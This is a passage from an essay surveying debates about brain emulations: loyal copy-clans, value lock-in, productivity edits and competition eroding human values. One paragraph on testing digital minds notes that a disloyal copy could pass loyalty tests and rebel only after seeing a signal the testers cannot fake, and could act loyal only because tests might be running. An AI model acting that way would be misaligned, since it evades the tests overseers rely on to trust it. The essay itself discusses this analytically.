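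But a saved state preserves only the values an em had when it was saved. By the time any group is strong enough to enforce a settlement, its members may have been through many rounds of selection. Suppose Edith's group trains 1,000 copies of her, keeps the best performer, and repeats the process with copies of that winner. Suppose also that copies who care less about their friends perform very slightly better, with a correlation of 0.1. The best of 1,000 will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average in performance and, on average, about 0.3 below average in attachment to her friends. If every round produces fresh variation of the same size, and the changes last, the tenth winner will on average be more than three standard deviations less attached to her friends than the Edith who volunteered. The group will then preserve the tenth winner's values exactly, even though it may never have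 wanted the change.

Shulman warned that competition might give groups quite inhuman values before they learned to coordinate, and he suggested choosing, testing and educating the first ems with care. His advice depends heavily on timing, because values frozen early stay close to human ones, including any human mistakes, while a later freeze preserves whichever values competition has favored.

### Contracts instead of devotion

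Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), that property, contracts and trade could supply most of the gains Shulman described, at much lower cost than devotion could. Farmers who belonged to no superorganism have long faced starvation if their land didn't produce enough food. An em could accept the terms of her life before anyone created her, including that it would end when she could no longer pay for it. This requires people who would keep such bargains peacefully, and they should be much easier to find than people who would die for a clan. A loyal clan would still need the law to stop other clans from robbing or enslaving its members. Once there were courts for that, using them to settle disputes between its own copies would add little cost.

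This is a strong objection to the economic half of Shulman's case. A spur who agreed in the morning to be deleted in the evening gives her employer the same peak performance as a devoted one. If she changes her mind, the employer can still delete her because it controls the computer. Contracts could cover most training experiments too, although it is unpleasant to think about enforcing one against a copy whom an experiment has driven mad.

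Contracts work less well when no court can enforce them. Two countries on the edge of war can't sue each other, and a contract can't reliably restrain a police force if only the police could enforce it. In these cases it matters a great deal whether a billion officers want the same thing. Shulman's argument is therefore more convincing about armies, governments and treaties than about law firms.

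### The cost of being alike

Hanson also argued that a group built from brief copies of one central em would innovate much less. Copies who work at different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An all-rounder picked for her average performance across the tasks could do much worse at each one than a specialist in it.

Shulman's method doesn't require a single version, since he lets groups save new states after members have learned something. A group could keep several hundred specialists, all descended from one person, just as a body's liver cells and nerve cells share one set of genes. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) also draws on past evolutionary transitions, but uses them to reject the idea that intelligence will gather in a single, huge mind. This argument counts more against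 a group with one version than against a group of specialists.

A clan may not have the best specialist for every job. If Edith's best negotiator is 15% worse than another clan's, keeping the job within the clan makes sense only if loyalty is worth more than the difference. *The Age of Em* predicts that favouritism within clans would be a worse problem for ems than family favouritism is for us, and that ems would need strong policies against it. It also predicts that good work teams would combine different sources of information and styles of thinking. A superorganism could hire outsiders for such jobs, but it would then depend on contracts again.

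Hanson argues that keeping values the same seems to get harder as groups grow. The parts of one brain share values more fully than a family does, a family more than a species, and a firm is more united than a nation. Even perfect agreement on values doesn't guarantee good coordination. He concludes that groups of ems might be somewhat larger than today's organisations but needn't cover the world. In a note added to the post, he grants that workers who are all copies of one highly trained em would agree on values more easily, and so coordinate a bit better.

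His examples are weaker evidence about ems than they look, because no family or nation has been able to restore its members from a file. He also remarks that evolution has already strongly shaped human minds for loyal teams, so more loyalty would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. This is also weaker evidence than it looks, because human teammates were genetically different and had their own children to look after, so there was little selection for routinely dying for the team. Such sacrifice did evolve among insects, where colony members are often close relatives and most workers leave no offspring.

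Sharing the same values isn't enough to make copies loyal to their group either. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that ems who all believe the individual comes first would agree with each other but still make a poor superorganism. Copies of a selfish person have the same character but opposed interests. Groups would have to start with people who cared more about a cause than about themselves, or change people until they did.

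### Can a digital mind keep its goals?

Hanson doubts that values are a separate part of the mind that a group could hold fixed while the rest of the mind kept learning. If a lawyer's sense of fairness is bound up with the thousands of habits she uses in her work, teaching her a new trade may change what she thinks is fair.

Twelve years after his first paper on the subject, Shulman and two co-authors asked in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) whether an institution run by digital minds could pursue fixed goals for millions of years. They focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, because they expect it before ems. But much of their reasoning also applies to ems.

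They are most confident about storage. Computers can keep several copies of a file and go with the majority when the copies disagree. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of being wrong at some point, the majority will be wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, this falls to about 0.001%. A similar method protects long calculations. With the checks included, a calculation of *w* steps takes roughly *w* log *w* steps, so when it grows from a million steps to a trillion, the computation needed per step only doubles. An institution can protect itself against fires and earthquakes by keeping files in many places.

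In an online discussion of the paper, Finnveden conceded that storing every bit 25 times would be a big handicap in a competitive world. Protecting only the minds of a few decision-makers would take few resources. He also suggested that most random errors would split a group into squabbling factions instead of slowly corrupting its values, so even a group that didn't mind value drift would want to prevent such errors.

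An em can still change her mind. Error correction guarantees that the computer runs her correctly, which includes letting her learn. Finnveden and colleagues list reasons why human goals drift: aging, bodily changes such as hunger, pressure from others, and new facts and arguments. These responses probably helped our ancestors survive, and a faithful emulation would inherit most of them. An em need never go hungry, but she would still respond to pressure from her clan, and a good argument could still persuade her. Finnveden and colleagues therefore think that a newly designed mind would offer more control over its goals than an em would, though they admit that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the goals its designers intend.

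The remedy is to accept some drift in individuals but prevent it in the institution. Workers who need little experience often return to a tested state. Those who need more, such as researchers, work under supervisors who have been running for less time and must approve each new design. For an important decision, the institution wakes several copies of the original mind, describes the situation differently to each, and lets them compare conclusions. If a copy's verdict depends on the order in which she heard the arguments, something has probably gone wrong.

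This arrangement partly answers Hanson, because the group can have experienced specialists without trusting them completely. It works best against random changes, because copies from one saved state share any weakness. An argument that would change one copy's values might change those of every copy who heard it, and a vote among them wouldn't help. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that a sufficiently cautious institution could keep its members away from such arguments, and in the extreme case could stop philosophy altogether. That would protect the founders' values, but it would also prevent the group from improving them.

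Testing has limits too. An institution could interview thousands of copies of the same person, some relaxed and some under stress, and monitor their brain activity for signs of lying. Because the testers are at least as clever as the copy, they should notice any clue that would give the test away. But a disloyal copy could decide to rebel only after seeing something the testers can't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check and extremely hard to find. *The Age of Em* adds that ems who often face realistic simulated tests would behave especially loyally in any unusual situation, in case it was another test. That would be useful to a clan, but it means a copy may pass a test because she is cautious rather than loyal.

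Shortly before that paper appeared, Hanson had argued that minds which never die needn't have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of a book by the philosopher Will MacAskill, he pointed out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members and still change their values greatly, and that software doesn't die either but changes and "rots". Firms and cities, though, have never been able to bring back their founders and consult them. The software example is a bigger problem for Shulman, because an old program can stop working without changing at all once the systems around it have changed, and a saved em might likewise keep her values but become useless.

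Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to, but they are less sure of this than of the argument about storage. They are most confident about a civilisation that is willing to stop growing and inventing. They also assume that the institution already dominates the world and can use slow and expensive methods because it has no serious rivals. Shulman's 2010 argument depended on loyal groups winning while they still had competitors. The later work shows at most that a winner could stay as it was, so Hanson's points about cost still count against the claim that loyal groups would win.

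### Evidence that would decide between them

If ems existed, an experiment could largely settle the disagreement about whether values can be separated from skills. Researchers could make 1,000 copies of one em, train them for ten subjective years in a hundred different trades, and then give them all the same hard choices about what their group should do. If they still agreed almost as much as fresh copies do, a loyal group could grow very large without much supervision. If the lawyers and engineers wanted different things, and it took months of interviews to find out, Hanson would be right that shared values take a lot of work to maintain.

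It would also help to know how quickly a saved state goes out of date. A group that restores its members every 100 working hours and spends two hours briefing each new copy loses 2% of its time. If the work has changed so much that the briefing takes 50 hours, the group loses half. Faster innovation therefore favours Hanson's view over Shulman's.

An economist could compare teams whose members accept deletion under a contract with teams whose members are devoted to their clan. Equal output would mean that devotion adds nothing beyond what court-enforced contracts provide. The comparison would have to include jobs in which cheating is hard to detect, because loyalty should matter most there.

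Market shares would be the clearest evidence. Hanson expects about 1,000 clans to divide most of the wages, with rules to keep any one clan from dominating a firm or city. If a handful of clans kept taking a larger share even where courts worked well, Shulman's account would be more plausible. But in an economy that doubled every month, the trend might become clear only a few months before one group could make its values permanent.

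## Emulations edited to work harder

A clan can get better workers by finding the right person to copy, or by training many copies and keeping the best. Because an em is a running program, someone could also edit it. Hanson allowed for this in *The Age of Em* but assumed that nobody could make more than a few small adjustments. Alexander argued on Slate Star Codex in 2016 that a few small adjustments would be enough to remove nearly everything that made ems seem human.

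Engineers could edit an em without understanding the brain. Alexander compares them to someone who can't write a web page but can work out how to change its background colour. Psychiatric drugs already alter moods and desires, and engineers could simulate a drug's effect on only one region of an em's brain. They could test each edit in a randomised trial on thousands of identical copies, and reload any copy that the edit killed.

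### What the edits would remove

Hanson suggests that ems might suppress sexual desire, since it takes time and attention and they don't need sex to reproduce. The edit would work like castration, perhaps with a switch that the em controls herself. Hanson says only that this is possible, but Alexander expects it within "about ten minutes" of the first ems, since a high dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do it. Hanson's version could also weaken the wish for a partner, which fits badly with his forecast that most ems would be married. An em with this edit might lose romance but keep her friends, her curiosity and any free time she had.

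Alexander expects employers to keep all their ems focused by giving them a simulated stimulant all the time. The main drawbacks of stimulants such as Adderall are addiction and harm to health, but an em has no body to damage, and her employer can replace an addicted copy with a saved one. He mentions a song about an em who drafts contracts and starts wondering about philosophy on the job. The employer could raise the dose instead of deleting the em. The em would still have memories and opinions but couldn't turn to them during work, and on a subsistence wage there would be little time outside work.

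The last edit Alexander discusses is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. Surgeons can already do this, and for an em it would take a line of code. Ems who controlled their own reward systems could feel satisfied whenever they liked and would have no use for leisure. If employers had control, an em would enjoy whatever her employer wanted her to. Alexander considers this more abject than slavery. This em has lost any say in what matters to her, while a slave can at least hope for something his owner doesn't want. Reward control combined with permanent focus would produce workers who never think about anything except the task and never want to.

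### The ascended economy

Alexander thinks these edits would bring ems close to what he calls an ascended economy. He took the idea from the philosopher Nick Land, though he warns that he may be misreading Land. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor hopes to improve the world, its workers support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program, because each change is more profitable. Later, an automated fund owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If every company did the same, the economy could keep growing, and might even spread to other planets, without making anything anyone wanted.

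In *Ascended Economy?*, Alexander himself raised a good objection to this. People start the first companies to sell things to people, and later companies sell to those companies, so each should have a human customer somewhere down the line. Humans should also be the final owners. Production that served nobody could then arise only by accident. For example, a company that makes mining robots might take payment in steel, a steel company might take payment in mining robots, and the two could trade forever. Alexander also worries about long chains of companies in which each serves the next slightly badly. If each of a hundred companies kept 99% of the original purpose, only about 37% would be left at the end.

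If humans kept their property, even a fully automated economy would probably serve a few billion extremely rich customers. Alexander imagines them ordering glacier water from Pluto. The edited ems would get only the hardware they need to keep working.

That is why Scott Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex, sees "almost no interesting difference" between a world of fully edited ems and an ascended economy, since the thinking and the results would be the same in both. He isn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious, since they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness. At best, generous wireheading would make their world a weak version of one filled with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

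But if edited ems are conscious, their feelings matter a great deal. Ordinary factory software can't suffer, but an employer who controls an em's reward system could probably make her miserable, and might do so if misery made her work harder. A clan that keeps the original scan can also start the unedited person again, which is impossible in an economy that never contained people.

### An edit that saves 10%

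Such edits can spread even if no employer is cruel. Suppose Fay and Grace each have a clan of 50,000 equally good proofreaders. Running a copy costs $5,000 a year, and competition has brought the wage down to the same amount. Engineers then offer an edit that removes romantic love and so lowers the running cost to $4,500, since the computer no longer has to model it. Fay accepts the edit, but Grace refuses because she is in love.

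At first, each of Fay's copies has $500 a year left over, so nine of them can pay for a tenth. The extra copies compete for work until the wage falls to $4,500, and each of Grace's copies then loses $500 a year. Running more slowly doesn't help, because at half speed a copy earns $2,250 and costs $2,500. To break even, Grace's copies would have to do 11% more work than Fay's in the same time. Otherwise they have to live on savings or charity until the money runs out. This would happen even if Fay's were the only clan in the trade to accept the edit, because her copies could fill every job.

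If Grace accepted the edit, she would stay in business but be no richer, because clients get the whole saving, and the next edit would put her in the same position. After ten edits that each cut costs by 10%, the wage would be about $1,740. A clan that had accepted nine and refused the tenth still couldn't cover its costs. In a comment below Hanson's reply to Alexander on Overcoming Bias, a reader added that researchers could charge a share of edited ems' wages, which would lead many people to look for such edits.

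The example assumes that the edit doesn't harm the work. If Fay's copies cost 10% less to run but did 12% less proofreading, each page would cost about 2% more, and Grace would keep her job. Hanson thinks many edits would be like this.

### Hanson's reply

In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that Alexander has too little respect for how human minds work. The parts of the mind exist because they helped our ancestors compete in earlier settings. Hanson accepts that the most competitive ems wouldn't be exactly like us, but he thinks it makes more sense to repair and reuse old parts than to start from scratch. Breaks, daydreaming, love and sex are examples of such parts, for the reasons he gave in his account of em working life. He adds that people who focus only on their tasks often lose out to colleagues who also attend to relationships and office politics.

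Office politics is a weak example. Someone who is good at it may win a promotion at a colleague's expense without making the firm more productive. An employer who could edit the whole team might gladly remove that skill from everyone, but a clan that had to win contracts from strangers would want to keep some of it.

Hanson defends workaholics in the same reply, and he also uses Alexander's own working life to argue against the edits. He doubts that Alexander would get much more done on drugs that made him forget sex and concentrate on his immediate tasks.

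This is a strong defence of ems with few or no edits, but a weak one of fully edited ems. A workaholic psychiatrist can get bored, change jobs or write an essay about whether it was all worth it, and Alexander's complaint is about workers who can do none of these things. Hanson partly concedes the point. He says that he isn't offering "any long term assurances" and that it is reasonable to worry about what we will lose. He claims only that he can't see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early em era, which might be over within months because ems run so fast.

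### Stimulants and difficult work

Trials of stimulants in healthy people offer some evidence on who is right. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) gave 40 adults a placebo, methylphenidate (Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil in separate sessions at least a week apart, without telling them which was which. In each session, participants tried eight puzzles twice, choosing the most valuable set of items that would fit into a knapsack. They found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs made no clear difference to how often they did so, but the average value of their answers fell slightly on the drugs.

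The drugs did make them work harder. On methylphenidate they took about 50% longer, according to Good Morning America's *'Smart' drugs may backfire when used as cognitive enhancers, study finds*. They also moved items in and out of the knapsack more often, but gained less from each move because they searched less systematically. People who made the most productive moves on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. An em pays for every second of thought, so if she took 50% longer to do equally good work, the work would cost 50% more.

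Other studies make stimulants look a little better. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of people who weren't short of sleep. Methylphenidate improved performance on cognitive tests by 0.21 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 58th percentile. Modafinil improved it by 0.12, and dextroamphetamine had no detectable effect. *Doping im Schachsport* (Wessendorf, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 39 chess players played more than 3,000 games against a program set to match their strength. They won 3.1% to 5.9% more games on modafinil, methylphenidate or caffeine than on a placebo, but they also thought for longer and lost more games by running out of time.

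Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, tested 75 students on four short texts. One group took methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam the next day, and a third took only placebos. The groups' marks did not differ significantly, but students who took the drug before the exam averaged 40.9 points out of 72, compared with 37.8 in the placebo group. With about 25 students in each group, the trial was too small to show whether this 8% difference was due to chance. A real improvement of that size would decide most contests between clans whose wages barely cover their costs, so a trial like this can't show that ems like Grace would be safe.

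Kay, Wheelock and colleagues (2025), in *Stimulant medications affect arousal and reward, not attention networks*, suggest a reason why the benefits are so modest. They compared brain scans of 5,795 children, 337 of whom had taken a stimulant that morning. The two groups differed mainly in brain networks involved in wakefulness and reward, with no detectable difference in the attention networks. Scans of five adults with and without methylphenidate showed a similar pattern. Taking stimulants was associated with better school grades among children who had ADHD or slept too little, but not among well-rested children without ADHD. The children weren't randomly assigned to take stimulants, so other differences between them may explain some of these results. *Methamphetamine modulates functional connectivity signatures of sustained attention and arousal* reports that methamphetamine strengthened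 a network linked to sustained attention, so the question isn't settled.

If Kay and colleagues are right, stimulants mostly make people more awake and dull tasks more rewarding. Hanson's ems would gain little from that, because employers would copy people who love their work and start them from a well-rested state. This supports Hanson's view that the edit isn't worth much, but only because selection has already produced workers who rarely want to do anything else. It also suggests that permanent focus and reward control are more alike than Alexander's account implies, since stimulants seem to work partly by changing what people find rewarding.

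Present-day drugs may also be a poor guide to the best edit an employer could find, because they spread through the whole brain, while Alexander imagines edits confined to one region. Targeting one region might not remove the trade-offs, though. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes an experiment in which weak electrical stimulation of one brain area helped people learn numerical material but made them worse at using it automatically. Stimulating a different area had the reverse effect.

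A better argument for Alexander is that an edit doesn't have to work for the average person. In the knapsack trial, people's productivity on the placebo accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in their productivity on methylphenidate, so some good performers probably stayed good. An employer could try a thousand edits on copies from each of a thousand clans and keep the best combination. Human trials can't rule out that one of those million combinations would be very profitable.

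### Breaks and long days

The evidence that breaks help is mixed, though Hanson calls their benefits robust. *Give me a break!* (Albulescu, Macsinga and colleagues, 2022) combined experiments on breaks of up to ten minutes, covering 22 samples and 2,335 participants. Breaks increased vigour and reduced fatigue, both by about 0.35 standard deviations. Performance rose by only 0.16 standard deviations overall, which could have been chance, and the benefits were clear only in less demanding tasks. Longer breaks helped more, so difficult work may need breaks longer than ten minutes.

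Schubert and Wang (2024), in *Self-Detrimental Avoidance of Rest*, found a larger effect in an online labour market experiment with 832 participants in South Africa. Compulsory rest raised productivity by 0.3 standard deviations. They suggest that people may work too much if they don't realise how much rest helps them. If so, a well-informed employer would insist on breaks that some workers would otherwise skip.

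Long days can also make decisions worse. The Economist's *The dangers of decision fatigue* describes a study of loan officers at a large bank who each assessed 46 loan restructuring requests a day. Tired people tend to choose the answer that takes the least thought, which for these officers was refusal. A stimulant might keep an em at her desk for longer without improving her judgement, much as it kept people working on the knapsack puzzles. Her employer might do better to let her rest or start a fresh copy.

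Neither the break nor the fresh copy frees her to think about other things. *Breaking Good*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports Paul Green's research on fruit harvesters. Green argues that people can rest physically and still benefit from keeping their minds on the job. Fruit picking is physical work, so this may not apply to proofreading. If it does, an employer could give an em regular breaks and still edit out any thought of friends or philosophy during them.

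### When an edited em stops being the same person

Neither Alexander nor Hanson says exactly when an edited em stops being a continuation of the person scanned. Alexander describes a spectrum from present-day humans to ems with leisure, then ems without it, and finally the ascended economy. He seems to think nothing important is left once employers combine permanent focus with reward control, because the em then has no thoughts or wishes apart from her task. Losing sexual desire is only a step in that direction. Hanson sets no limit, and he doubts the most productive early ems would be anything like Alexander's extreme case.

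On Parfit's view, the answer depends on how much of her memory, intentions and character carries over. Most of it would survive the loss of sexual desire, as it does when age or medication has the same effect on a human. Permanent focus would leave her memories intact but stop them from influencing most of her day. Reward control would do the most damage, because her plans would come from her employer rather than from what she wanted the day before. But if the employer took control slowly enough, she might survive the whole process, as the bookkeepers did.

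The writer Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, thinks the number of changes a mind has been through matters most. Sotala compares ems and other altered minds to an experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman, who put viral RNA on a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. Shorter strands copied themselves faster, and after 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. Sotala expects that a mind freed from one of the constraints that shaped humans might still be recognizable as once human, but a mind freed from enough of them would not.

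Hanson and Sotala both start from the idea that human traits exist because they were useful to our ancestors. Hanson concludes that most of these traits will still be useful to ems, while Sotala concludes that they will disappear once they stop being useful. How many traits stay useful probably depends on the job, as with Caplan's docile workers. Spiegelman's RNA could lose 95% of its length because the dish supplied everything else it needed. Similarly, a proofreader whose clan finds her clients and handles her money may need little beyond the ability to spot errors, but a manager would need far more of her original mind.

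The switch Hanson mentions might let a proofreader keep the parts of herself that her job doesn't need. She could turn off her affection for her partner at the start of a shift and turn it back on at the end. But under permanent focus she might never think of turning it back on. She would need a timer her employer couldn't cancel, and enough free time after each shift for the affection to be of use to her.

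## Bostrom's two scenarios of competition without value

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if competition went beyond editing minds, like the proofreader's, and took them apart. He described two ways in which uploaded humans could keep growing richer and cleverer while everything that makes their world worth having disappears. In one scenario, no conscious being remains. In the other, people are still conscious but never have time for love, play or art.

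Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has led from microbes to minds, science and rising incomes, and so will probably keep leading somewhere good. He thinks this record is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life began, it died out before anyone there could wonder about its origins. Everyone who did wonder would live on one of the lucky planets and look back on a long run of success, just as we do. And even if the rise of intelligence was inevitable, evolution needn't continue in a direction we would like. Bostrom doesn't predict either scenario, and argues only that nobody has good grounds for ruling them out.

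### Minds taken apart

The outsourcing scenario starts with people who upload and copy themselves. Engineers gradually learn to isolate single abilities, such as arithmetic, and to connect one person's ability to another person's mind. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An upload then stops doing her own arithmetic because a firm rents out a better module for less than her own costs to run. Later she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module to examine her goals and make her decisions. An upload who keeps all these abilities may enjoy using them, but she pays more for the same result and can afford fewer copies of herself.

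The result may be a network of modules that trade with each other and feel nothing. Bostrom compares them to companies and states, which are also highly complex. Most people assume that a company has no feelings beyond those of the people in it, and they close it without guilt if it does nobody any good. A world made only of such structures could be immensely rich, but nobody would be there to benefit. Bostrom objects to the machines' lack of consciousness, not to minds running on silicon.

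This couldn't happen if abilities work well only in combination. A mathematics module might have to fit a language module so closely that the cheapest bundle was still about the size of a human mind. Bostrom accepts this possibility but sees no strong reason to expect it, because human minds suit brains that can't copy a single ability or exchange large amounts of data with other brains. Consciousness might also be hard to remove. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, suggests that any intelligent mind able to reflect on itself may be conscious to some degree, and an executive module that runs somebody's whole life might well need to reflect on itself.

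Carlsmith also distinguishes work from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. Parents who hire a guard for their children don't need the guard to love the children. Likewise, an upload could rent everything her job requires and keep her taste for music. Outsourcing threatens her only when it extends to the part of her that enjoys the music. She doesn't want to give that part up, so competition would have to force her to, by favouring rivals who no longer pay for such a part in themselves.

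People could more easily resist losing everything valuable if it happened in one visible step. If researchers could show that removing a certain circuit ended consciousness, voters could ban its removal, and most customers would probably refuse it anyway. Many small losses are harder to stop. Suppose an upload values 1,000 activities equally and measures how good her life is by multiplying the number of activities she keeps by the amount of hardware available for enjoying them. Each activity she gives up brings her 1% more hardware. She accepts the first trade because she loses only 0.1% of her activities. By her own measure, she should stop when about 100 activities remain, because after that each trade would lose her more than it gained. By then she has nearly 8,000 times her original hardware but has lost nine-tenths of her interests, and she may no longer care whether she stops. Even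 if she does stop, a rival who keeps trading will end up with more hardware than she has.

### All work and no play

In Bostrom's other scenario, value could be lost even if the competitors remain conscious. He lists things people enjoy for their own sake, such as humour, games, dancing, friendship, philosophy and parenting. These activities helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but he sees no guarantee that they will stay useful. The most successful future lives might consist of dull, intense work "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

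The workers might not mind working constantly. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns readers not to judge this by imagining how they would feel if they worked all the time and never saw the people they love. According to *Superintelligence 18*, he considers how people feel at work today, whether employers would select people who like working, and whether happiness makes anyone work harder. These considerations don't settle the question, but even if every worker were content, the world in this scenario would still have no jokes, music or friends.

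Even the handsome virtual offices that Hanson expects might not last. A commenter on that reading guide argued that ems who didn't care about their surroundings would give all their attention to the job and outcompete those who did care. How soon this happened would depend on how distracting the offices were. An office that takes one second of an em's attention a day would survive for a long time, but one that takes an hour would not.

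### Why old pleasures might stop paying

People today spend a great deal on things that don't help them reproduce. Bostrom attributes part of this to human desires being out of balance with present conditions. Anyone who simply wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs as often as they could, but hardly anyone does. Evolution gave people a desire for sex and an affection for children, which was enough before contraception. Bostrom thinks that if technology stopped changing, people would probably evolve to want offspring directly or to dislike birth control.

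Uploads could reach that balance much sooner. Bostrom thinks their population might double in days or less. He concludes that a state which guaranteed every upload an income and allowed unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt, however fast its economy grew. If the economy doubled every month and the population every week, then after half a year the economy would be 64 times as large and the population 67 million times as large, so average income would have fallen to about a millionth of what it was.

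This can't explain all human play, because people danced and joked long before they were rich. Bostrom turns to the theory that some displays evolved because they are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can bear the burden of its tail, so peahens can trust the tail as a sign of health. Similarly, wit may show a quick mind, and a lavish party may show wealth. Future minds may keep wit and parties if they still need to impress each other.

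Bostrom doubts it. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without mates. They may also have more efficient ways to prove their qualities. Professional lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect an upload directly would not need to judge her by her sense of humor. Some kinds of display are also not worth keeping. Chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest, competed by publicly destroying huge amounts of their own wealth. Future minds might well keep that kind of display but not music.

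The best reply comes from Millidge, who argues in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) that competition produced love, friendship and play in the first place. Groups whose members help each other defeat loners, anger deters cheats, and curiosity leads animals to discover new ways of living. Competition also doesn't make everything alike. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean but remain extremely diverse, partly because when one species succeeds, others gain by specialising against it.

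This argument is strong against the view that competition destroys values by its nature, but weaker against Bostrom, who agrees that human pleasures were once useful and asks whether they will stay so. Millidge also says that cooperation needs parties who are roughly equal in power, gain from trade, and meet often enough to build reputations. They must also be unable to calculate every consequence, because that inability is why people follow simple rules such as not stealing. Digital minds might merge instead of trading, work out exactly when cheating would benefit them, or read each other's minds, which would make cheating nearly impossible. Millidge thinks such a world could be extremely cooperative, but that many human values would be of little use in it. Direct inspection of minds could replace friendship as a reason for trust, just as it replaces jokes as proof of intelligence.

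### Dying out or falling behind

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for those who keep their consciousness and their interests, and he compares them to hobbyists. Single-minded competitors could gradually take over everything the hobbyists own until no hobbyists survive, as usually happens when one species outcompetes another. Alternatively, the hobbyists could keep their numbers and their property but become an ever smaller part of a growing world.

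Bostrom counts the shrinking share as a disaster too, because the competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. He is treating lives that never exist as a loss, which Hughes refused to do in his debate with Hanson. By Hughes's standard, a galaxy of mindless factories with a billion happy hobbyists would have no victims. Bostrom also doubts that the hobbyists could protect their property in the long run, which should worry people on either side of that debate.

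Bostrom doesn't want to get rid of every mindless competitor. Robots that owned property and felt nothing could be useful if they made the world so much richer that the hobbyists had more wealth in total, even with a smaller share of it.

### The growth race

Suppose two lineages of ems start at the same size. The first puts everything into growth, while the second gives up a fraction *c* of its growth rate to keep its music and friendships. When the first has doubled *n* times, the second is 2⁻ᶜⁿ times as large as the first.

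| Growth rate given up | Relative size after 10 doublings | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.1% | almost nothing |
| 1% | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 93% | 50% |

Suppose two lineages start at the same size, and one grows 10% more slowly because it cares about things other than growth. By the time its rival has doubled 100 times, it will be about 1/1,000 of the rival's size. If it grows only 0.1% more slowly, it will still be about 93% of the rival's size. The dispute over Bostrom's scenarios is therefore largely about how much caring about other things slows growth.

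The number of doublings also matters, and it is limited. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. An economy that used energy in proportion to its size could double only about 44 times before it used all of the Sun's output. At one doubling a month, that would take less than four years. A lineage with a 10% handicap would then be about 5% of its rival's size, and one with a 0.1% handicap about 97%. Growth would have to slow after that, because the economy could not expand to other stars faster than light.

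These figures assume that each lineage keeps what it has. Grace's clan of proofreaders had higher costs than Fay's and couldn't expect to last even ten doublings, because it rented its hardware and had to pay the rent from falling wages. A clan that owned its hardware could survive a much larger handicap, as long as nobody stole the hardware.

### What it costs to keep a value

A lineage can keep a value and wait to act on it. A group that wanted to create happy lives could compete as hard as anyone until it was safe from its rivals, and only then spend its resources on happiness. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi traces this argument to Shulman in 2012.

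Suppose two civilisations race to settle distant galaxies with machines that build copies of themselves. Each machine needs enormous files for navigation and manufacturing. An instruction to create happy lives later might make these files a billionth larger and slow the machine by a trillionth. After ten billion light years, the machine would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than the difference luck would make. The expansion of the universe also puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the race is too short for such a small handicap to matter.

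Waiting would be much harder for ems. They would have to do the work during the race, and 44 monthly doublings would feel like more than 3,600 years to ems who ran at 1,000 times human speed. If they worked all that time without music or friends, the all-work scenario would already have happened to them. They might also no longer want what they had been saving for, unless the clan regularly restored them from saved copies.

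Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, makes a broader case for optimism, arguing that natural selection favours patience over selfishness. People who want to fill the universe with happy lives have as much reason to gather resources as people who want to fill it with copies of themselves. Suppose two investors start with equal sums and earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends half her gains. After a century, the patient investor is about 105 times richer, whatever she wants the money for.

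Christiano thinks that people's wishes for the distant future are kinder than their everyday wishes, so patience should favour altruism. He guesses that a world shaped by humanity's long-term wishes might be ten times worse by his standards than one shaped by his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. He also thinks altruists could create most of the value in the world with 1% of the world's resources. Even if he is right, they could create far more if they also had the other 99%.

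Patience alone is not enough, because it helps a patient mind that values ledgers as much as one that values music. Christiano's argument also requires minds that can plan over very long periods and pass on their values accurately. He says that humans do neither well, and that this is why history doesn't show the pattern he expects. A commenter objected that minds with such stable values might be too inefficient to compete with other designs. Christiano conceded that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence. He expected people to handle this, with more than 50% confidence but not 90%.

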